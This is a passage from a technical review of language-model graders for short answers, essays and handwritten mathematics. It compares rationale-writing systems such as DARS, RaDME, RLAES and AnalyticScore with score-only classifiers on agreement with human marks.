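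A path through the tree is one complete set of decisions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those decisions. To turn a path into a mark, the researchers used GPT-4 to translate the written rubric into a short Python program that counts the "yes" decisions and applies the thresholds. The tree's mark is the mark the program gives the most probable path.

Suppose a question has three key elements worth one point each, and GPT-4 says "yes" to them in nine, six and two of its ten replies. There are eight possible paths:

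| Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Probability | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 | 2 |
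| No | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 1 |

The likeliest path has a probability of 0.432 and gives 2 points. Adding up all the paths that lead to 2 points gives 0.516, so 2 is also the likeliest mark. (The example keeps each probability fixed. In the real trees, GPT-4 saw its earlier decisions before making the next one, so the probabilities could differ between branches.)

The most likely path through the tree does not always lead to the most likely mark. If GPT-4 output "yes" for each of the three elements six times out of ten, the most likely path would credit all three, with a probability of 0.216, and the tree would give 3 points. But three other paths give 2 points, each with a probability of 0.144, so the total probability of 2 points would be 0.432, twice that of 3 points.

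The trees' marks were not especially accurate. Their overall QWK across the four public questions and two private sets was 0.726, and the lowest was 0.583 on question 6, which has eleven key elements and so gives errors many chances to build up. For that question, 93% of the trees had at least one path that reached the human mark, but the most probable path reached it for only 75% of the answers. The trees were therefore more useful as a source of training data than for marking, because the researchers knew the human marks and could choose paths that agreed with them.

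In a trial on only one of the private questions, Li and colleagues also tested how much accuracy is lost when the mark has to follow from the stated decisions. For each of twelve versions of the prompts, they had the program and GPT-4 each apply the rubric. GPT-4 did better in ten of the twelve, apparently by ignoring some of its own earlier decisions, but its average advantage in QWK was small, at about 0.013. The researchers kept the program because they wanted rationales that matched the marks.

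### Training on the paths

GPT-4 produced the training data by summarising each chosen path as a single rationale, with the mark, the rubric rule and quotations from the student. Querying the trees cost about $5,060 for roughly 10,100 answers. The researchers then trained Mixtral 8×7B, an open decoder, in two stages.

The first stage was ordinary fine-tuning on rationales from the paths whose marks were closest to the human ones. The second was preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of rationales for the same answer. In each pair, the preferred rationale reached the human mark and the rejected one did not. The loss is

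L = −log σ( β [ log (π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺)) − log (π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻)) ] ).

Here r⁺ is the preferred rationale and r⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a rationale, and π₀ is the probability it assigned after the first stage. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred rationale becomes more likely than it was after the first stage, or the rejected one less likely. Li and colleagues added the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred rationale because DPO alone could damage the model's output.

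This stage trains the model more strongly to get the mark right than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the two rationales in a pair always give different marks. It still doesn't account for the size of the error, since a rationale whose mark is one point off can serve as the rejected example just as well as one that is three points off.

When the trained Mixtral marks a new answer, it writes a rationale directly, without building a tree, and a separate classifier extracts the mark from the text. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the first sentence states the mark ("The student's answer scored 2 points") and the reasons follow. Like AERA, then, it normally gives the score before the reasons, so its better marks must come from its base model and training.

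| Grader | Overall QWK, six datasets |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier, score only | 0.843 |
| Mixtral after fine-tuning and DPO | 0.825 |
| Mixtral after fine-tuning only | 0.783 |
| Thought tree, most probable path | 0.726 |
| AERA | 0.597 |

Li and colleagues describe the final result as a 38% improvement on AERA, but one dataset inflates this figure. AERA failed almost completely on the smaller private set, which had only 358 training answers, scoring 0.002. On the four public questions, AERA averaged 0.716, the same as in 2023, and the improvement was 16%.

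The researchers repeated the training with LLaMA 3 8B, a smaller decoder, using the same rationales. After fine-tuning, it reached a QWK of 0.792, slightly better than Mixtral's 0.783. After DPO, LLaMA scored 0.808 and Mixtral 0.825. With the training data and output held constant, changing the base model moved overall QWK by less than 0.02 in either direction. Turning on sampling, so that the models no longer always chose the most likely next token, had a larger effect, lowering QWK by 0.038 for LLaMA and 0.035 for Mixtral.

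The choice of base model mattered much more on questions left out of training. When question 2 was left out, the fine-tuned Mixtral scored 0.674 on it and LLaMA scored 0.440. DPO raised LLaMA's score to 0.512 but lowered Mixtral's slightly, to 0.659. Mixtral still scored higher on this question than AERA, which had trained on it.

### DARS: a reasoner and a critic

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used the same trees to teach a model to correct mistakes. In their system, DARS, a reasoner writes a mark and rationale, and a critic either objects or ends the discussion. If the critic objects, the reasoner writes a new version. The mark can therefore change in response to the critic's objection, whereas the earlier systems could not change a mark once they had stated it.

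The training data came from pairs of paths for the same answer, one with the right mark and one with a wrong mark. The researchers wrote each path as a list of ones and zeros and subtracted the wrong path from the right one. If the right path is (1, 1, 0) and the wrong path is (1, 0, 1), the difference is (0, 1, −1), which shows that the wrong path missed the second element and wrongly gave credit for the third. GPT-4 turned these differences into written criticism. Through ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoner learned to write first drafts and revise them after criticism, and the critic learned to write the criticism and to output a stop signal when the mark was right.

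In one example, a student described how tRNA matches codons on the mRNA and brings amino acids that ribosomes join together. The reasoner first counted four key elements in the answer and gave it 3 points, but one of those elements, mRNA leaving the nucleus, was something the student had not mentioned. The critic pointed out two other elements that the answer did not state explicitly. The reasoner then counted three elements and lowered the mark to 2, the correct score.

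The main comparison used LLaMA 3B for all the graders that write rationales:

| Grader | Overall QWK | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier, score only | 0.843 | 75% |
| DARS, reasoner and critic | 0.811 | 72% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.790 | 69% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.788 | 70% |
| DARS reasoner, first draft | 0.784 | 69% |
| DARS reasoner with GPT-4 as critic | 0.628 | 61% |

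The critic raised the reasoner's QWK by 0.027. Its gains in accuracy and F1 over both fine-tuning alone and DPO were statistically significant, but Li and colleagues do not mark the QWK gain as significant. DPO added almost nothing in this experiment, although it had added 0.042 with Mixtral a year earlier. On the public questions, it lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.790. The benefit of DPO seems to depend on the model or on how it is trained, since this experiment changed all of the model's weights and the Mixtral experiment changed only a small set of added ones.

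As a critic, GPT-4 lowered QWK on five of the six datasets and took nearly four rounds to stop, compared with about two for the trained critic. In one case, a student had named Golgi bodies, lysosomes and protozoa as ways of moving substances across the cell membrane. The reasoner correctly gave 0 points. GPT-4 replied with advice on how the student should revise, and the reasoner then wrote more study advice with no mark in it. GPT-4 was prompted for "constructive and actionable feedback" but was not told to check each key element, which may partly explain its poor results. The experiment shows that an untrained critic can make a grader much worse, but it is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 could do with better instructions.

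The trained critic also made mistakes. Asked for three missing details needed to repeat the acid-rain experiment, one student listed the volume of vinegar, the amount of rinsing water and the method of weighing. Li and colleagues say the answer deserved 1 point, but the reasoner gave it 2. The critic then raised an irrelevant objection about materials, and the reasoner increased the mark to 3, crediting the student with a remark about drying time that appears only in the question. In a sample checked by hand, the researchers judged 64% of the critic's objections to be correct, and the reasoner nearly always followed the critic.

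Several further experiments changed one part of DARS at a time:

- **One model for both jobs.** When the researchers trained a single model as both reasoner and critic, its marks got worse as it revised them. It gave poor criticism and could not tell when to stop.
- **Size.** They trained Qwen models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as reasoners and critics, and tested all 16 combinations. A larger critic improved accuracy and QWK more than a larger reasoner did.
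- **Base model.** LLaMA 3B and 8B and Qwen 3B and 7B gave similar results, and so did mixed pairs, such as a Qwen reasoner with a LLaMA critic.
- **Weaker rationales.** When the reasoner's training rationales came from ChatGPT, as AERA's had, performance fell by more than 10% on every measure, even with a strong critic.
- **Unseen questions.** A critic that had not trained on the private questions still raised the reasoner's QWK by about 1%, but it did about 3% worse than one that had.

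The results on base models and weaker rationales are the most useful for explaining AERA's loss. Changing the decoder made little difference, but going back to ChatGPT's rationales made a large difference. This agrees with the 2023 ablations, in which the same LongT5's performance depended heavily on the rationales it was trained on.

Li and colleagues found that removing the revision examples from the reasoner's training lowered its first-draft performance by nearly 5%, and concluded that learning to correct errors also improves marking. But in the main comparison, the model fine-tuned without revision examples scored 0.788, slightly better than the DARS reasoner's first draft at 0.784. That model was trained for four passes through its data and the DARS reasoner for only one, so the revision examples may have made up for the reasoner's shorter training.

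### The gap on public and private questions

The overall figures average four large public datasets with two small private ones. This hides a clear difference between the two groups, so the table shows average QWK recalculated for each. The DeBERTa results are identical in the 2024 and 2025 papers, so all the systems can be compared with the same classifier. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

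| Grader | Four public questions | Gap | Two private sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.833 | – | 0.862 | – |
| AERA (LongT5) | 0.716 | 0.117 | 0.358 | 0.504 |
| LLaMA 3B, fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.029 | 0.754 | 0.108 |
| LLaMA 3B, DARS | 0.818 | 0.015 | 0.798 | 0.064 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 0.783 | 0.051 | 0.783 | 0.079 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned with DPO | 0.831 | 0.002 | 0.812 | 0.050 |

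On the public questions, Mixtral with DPO almost matched the classifier on average. Mixtral was ahead by 0.022 on question 1 and 0.026 on question 5, and behind by 0.040 on question 2 and 0.018 on question 6. With only 426 to 599 test answers per question, differences of this size could change with a new sample or another training run. The near-tie therefore suggests no clear loss, but it doesn't prove that the two systems are equal. Accuracy was also similar, at 80% for the classifier and 79% for Mixtral.

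On the private sets, Mixtral still scored lower than the classifier in both QWK and accuracy, with accuracy about 5 percentage points lower. These sets have 440 and 358 training answers, compared with 1,018 to 1,437 for each public question. The gap was larger on these small sets, even though the extra information in rationales might be expected to help most when examples are scarce. The training setup may explain this, because each dataset had its own classifier, while Mixtral learned from all six together and the private answers made up only 13% of the original training data. The questions, exam and marking scales also differed, so the size of the datasets may not be the reason.

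On the public questions, AERA trailed the classifier by 0.117 here, compared with 0.100 in 2023. AERA's score had not changed, but the classifier used here, DeBERTa, did slightly better than Longformer, the one used in 2023.

The choice of questions may also matter. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of short-answer scoring, says that nearly every recent paper on ASAP-SAS leaves out QWK or some of the ten questions, and that this is no coincidence. The King's group reports QWK and had practical reasons for choosing its four questions, but it left out question 10, which *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) also lists as science. The near-tie covers four of the ten questions, none of them on reading or English.

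### What the comparisons leave open

Every comparison with the classifier changes several things at once. The classifier, DeBERTa, is an encoder that learned from human marks and outputs only a mark. Mixtral and LLaMA are decoders with many more parameters, and they output a paragraph. They learned from text written by ChatGPT or GPT-4 and filtered using human marks.

The published results don't include a Mixtral or LLaMA model trained on the same answers to output only a mark. If a score-only Mixtral reached 0.86 on the public questions, explaining would lower that figure by about 0.03, despite the near-tie with DeBERTa. If it reached only 0.80, the rationales would have improved the marks. The published results are consistent with either case. Between 2023 and 2024, the systems that produce rationales switched from LongT5 to a much larger decoder, while the score-only systems switched from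 one encoder to another. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because only the rationale-producing systems got a stronger base model.

The results rule out a fixed penalty of 0.10 for writing reasons, at least on these four questions. They also show that systems with the same kind of output can differ by far more than 0.10. The 2023 gap was mostly due to AERA and the rationales it learned from, and it does not reliably predict how much accuracy other graders would lose.

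### Later work by the group

The group has since built tools around these graders. *AERA Chat* (Li, Bobrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform where users can compare rationales from different models. *LearnLens* (Zhao, Bobrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback system for science teachers that includes a module for finding errors in students' reasoning.

The new training method in *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to accuracy. Its grader works through the mark scheme in steps before giving a mark, so errors in its reasons can affect the mark. In an example from the paper, a grader correctly credits two points of a four-mark answer, then rejects two more phrases that are correct but worded differently from the mark scheme, and gives 2 out of 4.

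To find such errors, Wu and colleagues stop the grader after each step, ask for the mark, and calculate the expected mark from the probability it gives to each possible mark. If the human mark is 4 and the expected mark drops from 3.5 to 2.2 after a step, that step is probably wrong. The model then rewrites only that step, using a checklist of the marking points, and continues from there. Wu and colleagues keep the rewritten version for training if it can lead to the right mark. On the private biology answers, however, 63% of the wrong attempts produced no usable correction.

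The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the grader marks each answer several times and learns to favour the attempts that earn higher rewards. The main part of the reward is 1 − |m − m\*| / M, where m is the grader's mark, m\* is the human mark and M is the maximum. If the human mark is 3 out of 4, a mark of 2 earns 0.75 and a mark of 0 earns 0.25. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning and the group's earlier use of DPO, this penalises large errors more than small ones. The grader also loses some reward if its expected mark strays too far from the human one along the way.

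Wu and colleagues used the same base model, Qwen3-8B, throughout, and tested it on GCSE answers that trained examiners had marked and on a Chinese set of short answers:

| Test answers | Qwen3-8B, no extra training | After both stages of EDIT |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE biology, questions seen in training | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| GCSE biology, new questions | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| GCSE physics, questions seen in training | 0.477 | 0.555 |
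| GCSE physics, new questions | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Chinese short answers, new questions | 0.727 | 0.794 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final mark brought smaller gains on the GCSE sets and lowered the average QWK on the Chinese answers to 0.689. Finding and correcting the faulty steps seems worthwhile, though each GCSE subject had only two or three new questions.

These gains cannot be used to calculate the accuracy gap between marking with and without reasons, because all the graders compared reason before they mark, and the test does not include the ASAP-SAS questions. Wu and colleagues can read the model's expected mark both before it writes any reasoning and after it finishes, so their method could help to measure that gap for the same model on the same answer. The measurement would still be imperfect, because a model trained to reason first has had little practice at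 marking without reasoning.

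## Whole systems compared on essays and handwritten mathematics

On essays, recent graders that write reasons for their marks agree with human markers about as well as score-only graders do, and sometimes slightly better. The leads are small, mostly 0.01 to 0.02 in QWK, and depend on which score-only grader the developers chose for comparison. Earlier essay results were more like the 2023 result on short answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues found that language models could explain their marks but did not outperform the best conventional graders.

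Much of the newer work uses the ASAP essays with ASAP++, which adds human marks for separate traits such as content, organisation, word choice and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). Each essay has an overall mark and four to six trait marks, depending on which of the eight topics it covers. Researchers calculate QWK for every trait on every topic, then average by trait or by topic. Averaging by trait gives voice the same weight as content, although markers judged voice on only one topic, with 723 essays, and content on all eight.

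The usual score-only comparator is ArTS, a T5 encoder-decoder from 2024 that writes the trait marks one after another and nothing else.

### RaDME: a mark, then a sentence of reasons

In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained RaDME, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, to write a trait mark and then a rationale for it. To produce the training rationales, they gave a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, each essay with its human marks and asked for one sentence on each trait. One student's essay about patience described waiting by a bus for the rest of a group. The human mark for organisation was 2 out of 6, and Llama's rationale was that the essay jumped from a general remark to a memory and had no clear conclusion.

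Giving Llama the marks avoided a problem that had hurt AERA, whose teacher model often wrote reasons for the wrong mark. Llama would have done this too if it had chosen the marks, since its own had a QWK of only 0.40. But Llama wrote its reasons to fit a mark it already had, so they may not be the human marker's reasons.

| Grader | Output | QWK by trait | QWK by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaDME | Mark, then rationale | 0.711 | 0.729 |
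| SaMRL (ArTS with reinforcement learning) | Marks | 0.705 | 0.722 |
| ArTS, large version | Marks | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| RaDME with the order reversed | Rationale, then mark | 0.682 | 0.706 |
| RaDME without rationales | Mark | 0.664 | 0.683 |

The last row comes closest to a controlled comparison. The base model, essays and training settings were the same, and only the rationale was missing. Adding it raised trait-level QWK by 0.047. RaDME gives the mark before the rationale, so the rationale can only have helped during training.

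But the version without rationales is a weak baseline. It scored 0.036 below ArTS, which also outputs only marks, partly because RaDME handles each trait separately, while ArTS can use the marks it has already written when it predicts the next one. ArTS's QWK fell to 0.683 when each trait had its own model, which accounts for about half of the difference. The rest may come from training settings that suited long outputs better than short ones. With rationales, RaDME leads ArTS by 0.011, but ArTS's own results vary by about 0.02 from one split of the data to another.

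Making RaDME give its reasons before the mark lowered QWK on all eight topics and put it below ArTS. Do and colleagues argue that a mark stated first anchors the explanation, whereas reasons written without one vary more and make the mark vary too. Their training data may also have favoured putting the mark first, because Llama had the mark when it wrote each rationale and a reasons-first model does not. Voice, the trait with the fewest essays, accounted for nearly a third of the total fall across traits.

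Do and colleagues also tried having the model write the marks and rationales for all traits in a single output. On one split of the data, QWK by trait dropped to 0.454. Each mark after the first then follows a growing amount of the model's own text, and they suggest that the model loses track of the essay.

### RMTS: another model's reasons as an input

In RMTS, the scorer takes a rationale as input instead of producing one. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, asked GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 8B to assess each trait against its rubric in about 50 words, without giving a mark. A smaller model then read the essay and these comments and output only the trait marks. They trained five small models with and without the comments, keeping the essays and output format the same. The table shows average QWK by topic.

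| Small model | Essay only | With GPT-3.5's rationales | With Llama's rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| LED | 0.663 | 0.705 | 0.696 |
| BART | 0.652 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.628 | 0.717 | 0.704 |
| Pegasus | 0.561 | 0.661 | 0.665 |

The rationales helped weak scorers a great deal but the strongest one very little. On a second collection of 3,930 argumentative essays, they raised T5's average from 0.488 to 0.522 but lowered Flan-T5's from 0.511 to 0.492 or less. BART's score rose by 0.17 with GPT-3.5's rationales but fell by 0.02 with Llama's.

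This experiment measures how much a second reader's comments help a scorer, rather than how much accuracy a scorer loses when it must explain its marks. The scorer, T5, never has to explain its marks and can learn to discount the comments. In one example, a student's letter in favour of computers received 4 out of 6 for content, organisation and conventions. Under the rubric, a 4 for content means the writing is clear and focused, but GPT-3.5 wrote that the ideas lacked depth and coherence, that the organisation was unclear and that the spelling and punctuation had significant problems. T5 can learn from thousands of examples that GPT-3.5's comments are harsh and that ones like these often accompany a 4, but a student who saw them beside the mark couldn't know that.

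RMTS also has to send the larger model a separate request for each trait of every essay it marks, while RaDME needs its larger model only during training.

### Marking from the rationale alone

Chu and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the scorer received only the rationale, without the essay. Most of their small models kept over 80% of the QWK they had reached with the essay, but Pegasus kept only about half or less.

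Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025), in *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, ran a better-controlled test on 1,800 essays from one ASAP topic, scored from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each marked every essay and justified the mark. The researchers then trained each of seven encoders separately on the essays, on GPT-4.1's rationales and on GPT-5's rationales. The human marks and the training-test split stayed the same, so only the input text differed.

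| Text the encoder read | Best QWK | Average of seven encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 0.850 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4.1's rationale | 0.819 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5's rationale | 0.803 | 0.790 |

All seven encoders did worse with either set of rationales than with the essays. These figures suggest that basing marks only on written rationales would lower performance by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on this topic.

The same rationales were still far more useful than the marks that came with them. GPT-4.1's own marks had a QWK of only 0.607, but an encoder given only its rationales reached 0.819. The rationales evidently covered much of what human markers care about, but GPT-4.1's marks did not reflect it accurately. Some of the improvement may be a correction for severity, which an encoder can learn easily. GPT-5 marked better than GPT-4.1, at 0.728, but its rationales were less informative, perhaps because Jiao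 and colleagues had told it to be succinct. Its rationales averaged 130 words, against 310 for GPT-4.1, which typically wrote twice as much as the student.

Combining the encoders gave the best result in the study. An ensemble of the seven essay-based encoders reached a QWK of 0.856, and adding the fourteen rationale-based ones raised this to 0.870. These figures come from the best of seven ways of combining the models, all compared on the same 360 test essays. In four of the seven, adding the rationale-based encoders lowered QWK. Jiao and colleagues also emphasise better F1 on essays with a mark of 0, but the test set probably held only about nine of those.

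### Reinforcement learning for marks and feedback together

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a grader for both good marks and good reasons. (The King's group's DPO training on thought trees rewarded rationales only for reaching the right mark.) RLAES, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Score Prediction*, is a clear example. It trains a 9-billion-parameter decoder, Qwen3.5-9B, to write feedback on an essay and then an overall mark. The total reward is

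r = −|s − ŝ| / (αM) + λf,

where s is the human mark, ŝ is the model's mark, M is the width of the marking scale and f is the quality of the feedback from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues set α to 0.1 and λ to 1.

On a 0–3 scale, the penalty for a mark that is one point off is 1 / (0.1 × 3) = 3.33. An attempt with perfect feedback and a mark one point off therefore receives −2.33, while an attempt with worthless feedback and the right mark receives 0. On this scale, a more accurate mark always outweighs better feedback, and feedback separates only attempts whose marks are equally accurate. On the 0–60 scale, the penalty for one point is only 0.17, so better feedback can outweigh a small error in the mark.

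To measure f, the researchers wrote 166 yes-or-no checks for the eight topics, such as whether the feedback identifies the student's position and whether its claims match the essay. Another language model answered them. Because this is slow, the researchers normally ran the checks at only one training step in 30, and more often when the average fell below 0.83. The feedback reward was active in 290 of 6,075 steps.

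| Grader (all Qwen3.5-9B) | Overall QWK | Share of feedback checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to output only a mark | 0.784 | – |
| RLAES, rewarded for marks only | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| RLAES, rewarded for marks and feedback | 0.803 | 0.679 |

The model passed 61.8% of the checks before any of this training, so rewarding marks alone made its feedback worse. Two evaluators compared feedback on 240 essays. They preferred the untrained model's feedback to the marks-only version's in 89% of cases, and the full system's to the marks-only version's in 96%. Adding the feedback reward fixed the problem without making the marks less accurate. Jin and colleagues did not train a version without the reward for marks, so the effect of rewarding feedback alone is unknown.

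In the training records for the first topic, QWK rose from 0.05 to above 0.83 when only the marks were rewarded. The feedback score rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433. The marks stayed accurate while the feedback written before them got worse, so they cannot have depended much on its quality. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model used the feedback to help it mark until it had learned to mark directly from the essay, after which nothing kept the feedback good.

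RLAES beat its score-only counterpart by 0.019 with the same base model and essays, but the two differed in training method as well as output. The score-only version learned by ordinary fine-tuning, which treats every wrong mark alike, while the RLAES reward penalises large errors more. The paper doesn't include a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to output only a mark, which would separate the effect of the training method from that of the output. Such training is possible, since SaMRL does it with T5, and *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to trait marks, using the error on each trait.

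The output of RLAES is also closer to feedback than to a rationale. One essay in the paper explains why a story about a winter hibiscus ends as it does, and human markers gave it 3, the top mark. The RLAES feedback calls the student's interpretation superficial and lists ways to improve it, which may be useful advice but does not explain a perfect mark.

### A score-only hint inside a reasons-first grader

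Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, combined several of these ideas in a system called HiFTS. It writes an analysis of the whole essay, then of each trait, and finally all the marks. A larger model that knew the human marks supplied the training analyses. The reinforcement-learning reward is

R = α(R_QWK + R_MSE) + (1 − α)R_CoT + δ.

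R_QWK rewards agreement with human marks, and R_MSE penalises squared error. R_CoT measures how close the analysis is in meaning to the larger model's, and δ is a small bonus or penalty for format. With α at 0.8, the reward depends mostly on the marks. R_CoT is a looser test than the RLAES checks, because an analysis can resemble the reference and still get a detail of the essay wrong.

The main results use 951 essays by Chinese primary school pupils. The base model in every row below except the second is Qwen2.5-7B.

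| Grader | Overall QWK | Average trait QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without reasons | 0.432 | 0.193 |
| BERT, overall mark only | 0.489 | – |
| Fine-tuned with reasons first | 0.528 | 0.387 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 0.579 | 0.420 |
| With BERT's mark as a hint | 0.656 | 0.439 |

Here reasons-first training raised overall QWK by 0.096 on the same base model, the opposite of what the reversed RaDME would suggest. However, the test set has only about 95 essays, and each figure comes from one training run. The version without reasons was again weak, since an older score-only network reached 0.519 overall and 0.396 on traits, almost the same as the version fine-tuned with reasons.

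The hint in the last row is a mark that HiFTS receives from a score-only BERT model before writing its analysis. Replacing it with a random mark lowered overall QWK to 0.502, below the result with no hint. The final mark therefore depends on a number that the written analysis does not account for. On the English ASAP++ essays, HiFTS with the same base model scored 0.704 by trait with the hint and 0.685 without it. ArTS scored 0.695.

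### VEHME: handwritten mathematics

Written reasoning should help a grader most in mathematics. VEHME (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes a photograph of a student's working, along with the question and a reference answer. It writes out its reasoning, marks the solution as correct or incorrect and, if it is incorrect, identifies where the error is. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text.

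Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, and then used reinforcement learning with a five-part reward. A correct verdict earns 1 point, as does a description of the error that QwQ-32B judges correct. A sufficiently long output earns 0.25, a fourth term also depends on length, and the fifth penalises repetition. The length bonus does not depend on the quality of the extra reasoning.

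The table shows results on 9,062 solutions to Korean school problems, about half of them correct. A separate component draws boxes around each line of handwriting to help the model read the page.

| Version | Right/wrong verdict correct | Error correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Without the boxes | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Without fine-tuning | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 46.9% | 39.2% |
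| Base model | 46.7% | 38.0% |

Fine-tuning alone had almost no effect, but it added about 10 points when reinforcement learning followed. It may have taught the model a format and a style of reasoning that helped only once reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts. Some of the remaining errors come from difficulty reading the images. Doubling the images' width and height raised verdict accuracy to 75.7%, and on the 100 most steeply tilted solutions, removing the boxes lowered accuracy from 75% to 62%.

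The full system matched GPT-4o on the Korean problems. It did much worse on a second collection, where its verdicts were right 62.6% of the time. About 85% of the solutions in that collection contain errors, so a grader that always reported an error would have been right more often.

None of these comparisons shows how accuracy differs with and without an explanation, because every version in the table reasons before its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues did not train one to output the verdict alone. They also did not remove any of the five rewards separately, so it is unclear whether rewarding correct error locations made the verdicts better or worse.

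### What essays add to the short-answer results

In the essay studies, RaDME and the large version of ArTS use the same T5 model, but only RaDME produces rationales, and it did slightly better. No such comparison was available for AERA and its base model, LongT5. An encoder-decoder of this family can therefore learn to explain its marks without losing 0.10 in QWK. But RaDME had far more training data than AERA, with nearly 13,000 essays in the collection and several marks for each.

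RaDME led ArTS by 0.026 on organisation and 0.014 on content, but by only 0.003 on the overall mark, which is the closest equivalent to the single mark on a short answer. RaDME scored 0.754 on the overall mark, below the 0.764 scored by an older score-only network that also predicts traits.

Graders that specialise in the overall mark do better still, so the choice of comparator matters. Chu and colleagues adapted RMTS to give only an overall mark. It scored 0.758, which they report easily beat NPCR, a score-only grader that uses BERT to compare pairs of essays. But when Jin and colleagues trained NPCR on one split of the same collection, it reached 0.793. For the fifth topic alone, Chu and colleagues report 0.766 for NPCR, while Jin and colleagues report 0.840. A different split of the data could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Compared with NPCR's 0.793, both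 RMTS and RaDME would trail a good score-only grader by at least 0.035 on the overall mark.

One version of RLAES is rewarded only for its marks but still writes feedback first. It is the only explaining grader here that its developers tested against NPCR on equal terms. With the same split and a separate model for each topic, it scored 0.808 to NPCR's 0.793. Its base model is many times larger than NPCR's BERT, but size alone did not produce the lead, because Qwen fine-tuned to output only a mark scored 0.788 on the same test.

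## Scores calculated from stated judgements, and explanations added afterwards

Developers can avoid asking one text generator for both the mark and the reasons. Some have a model make small judgements that a reader can see, such as whether an answer says that pythons are generalists, and then calculate the mark from those judgements. Others keep an accurate score-only model and explain its marks afterwards. On the ten ASAP-SAS questions, calculating the mark from judgements lowered QWK by about 0.06 on average and by 0.18 on the worst-affected question. Explaining a finished model's marks does not lower its accuracy, but the explanations account for only part of what the model does.

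### How AnalyticScore marks an answer

Kim and colleagues built a short-answer grader called AnalyticScore, which works in three steps. First, GPT-4.1 reads about 1,000 student answers to a question, without seeing any human marks, and lists 15 short statements that many students made and that set their answers apart from the rest. Each statement must contain a single idea, so "A because B" becomes two statements.

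Second, a smaller language model compares each answer with each statement and chooses a label. The label is 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 if it does neither. The model repeats the judgement until one label has come up three times.

Third, an ordinal logistic regression, a standard statistical model for ordered categories, turns the labels into a mark. Only this step uses human marks. The regression adds up one weight per statement:

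η = Σᵢ wᵢ,f(r,cᵢ)

Here r is the student's response, cᵢ is statement i, f(r, cᵢ) is the label, and w is the weight the regression learned for that label on that statement. The grader gives mark j if θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁, where the θs are thresholds the regression also learned.

One reading question asks how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. A student wrote that pandas and koalas are both specialists, that pandas eat "almost nothing but bamboo" and koalas almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, and that "Pythons are the generalists". The table uses this answer as an example, with five statements instead of 15. The weights are invented, as are all the statements except the one about pythons being generalists.

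| Statement | Weight for label 0 | Weight for label 1 | Weight for label 2 | Label given | Added to η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas are specialists | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Pandas eat almost only bamboo | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Koalas eat almost only eucalyptus | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pythons are generalists | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Pythons can live in many habitats | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |

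The total is 2.3. If an answer needs a total of 0 for 1 point and 1.8 for 2 points, this one gets 2.

Now suppose the labelling model misreads the student's wording and gives "Pythons are generalists" a 1. The total drops by 0.7 to 1.6, and the mark drops to 1. The label is wrong, but the explanation is still a true account of the mark, because only the labels went into the sum. A teacher who sees the label beside the student's sentence can correct it, add up the weights again and get 2. The same mistake on the bamboo statement would lower the total only to 1.9 and leave the mark at 2, so the teacher can also tell which mistakes change the mark. A teacher who finds a mistake in a written rationale can't work out how it affected the mark, because the mark may never have depended on the mistaken sentence.

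### Four principles, and what they leave out

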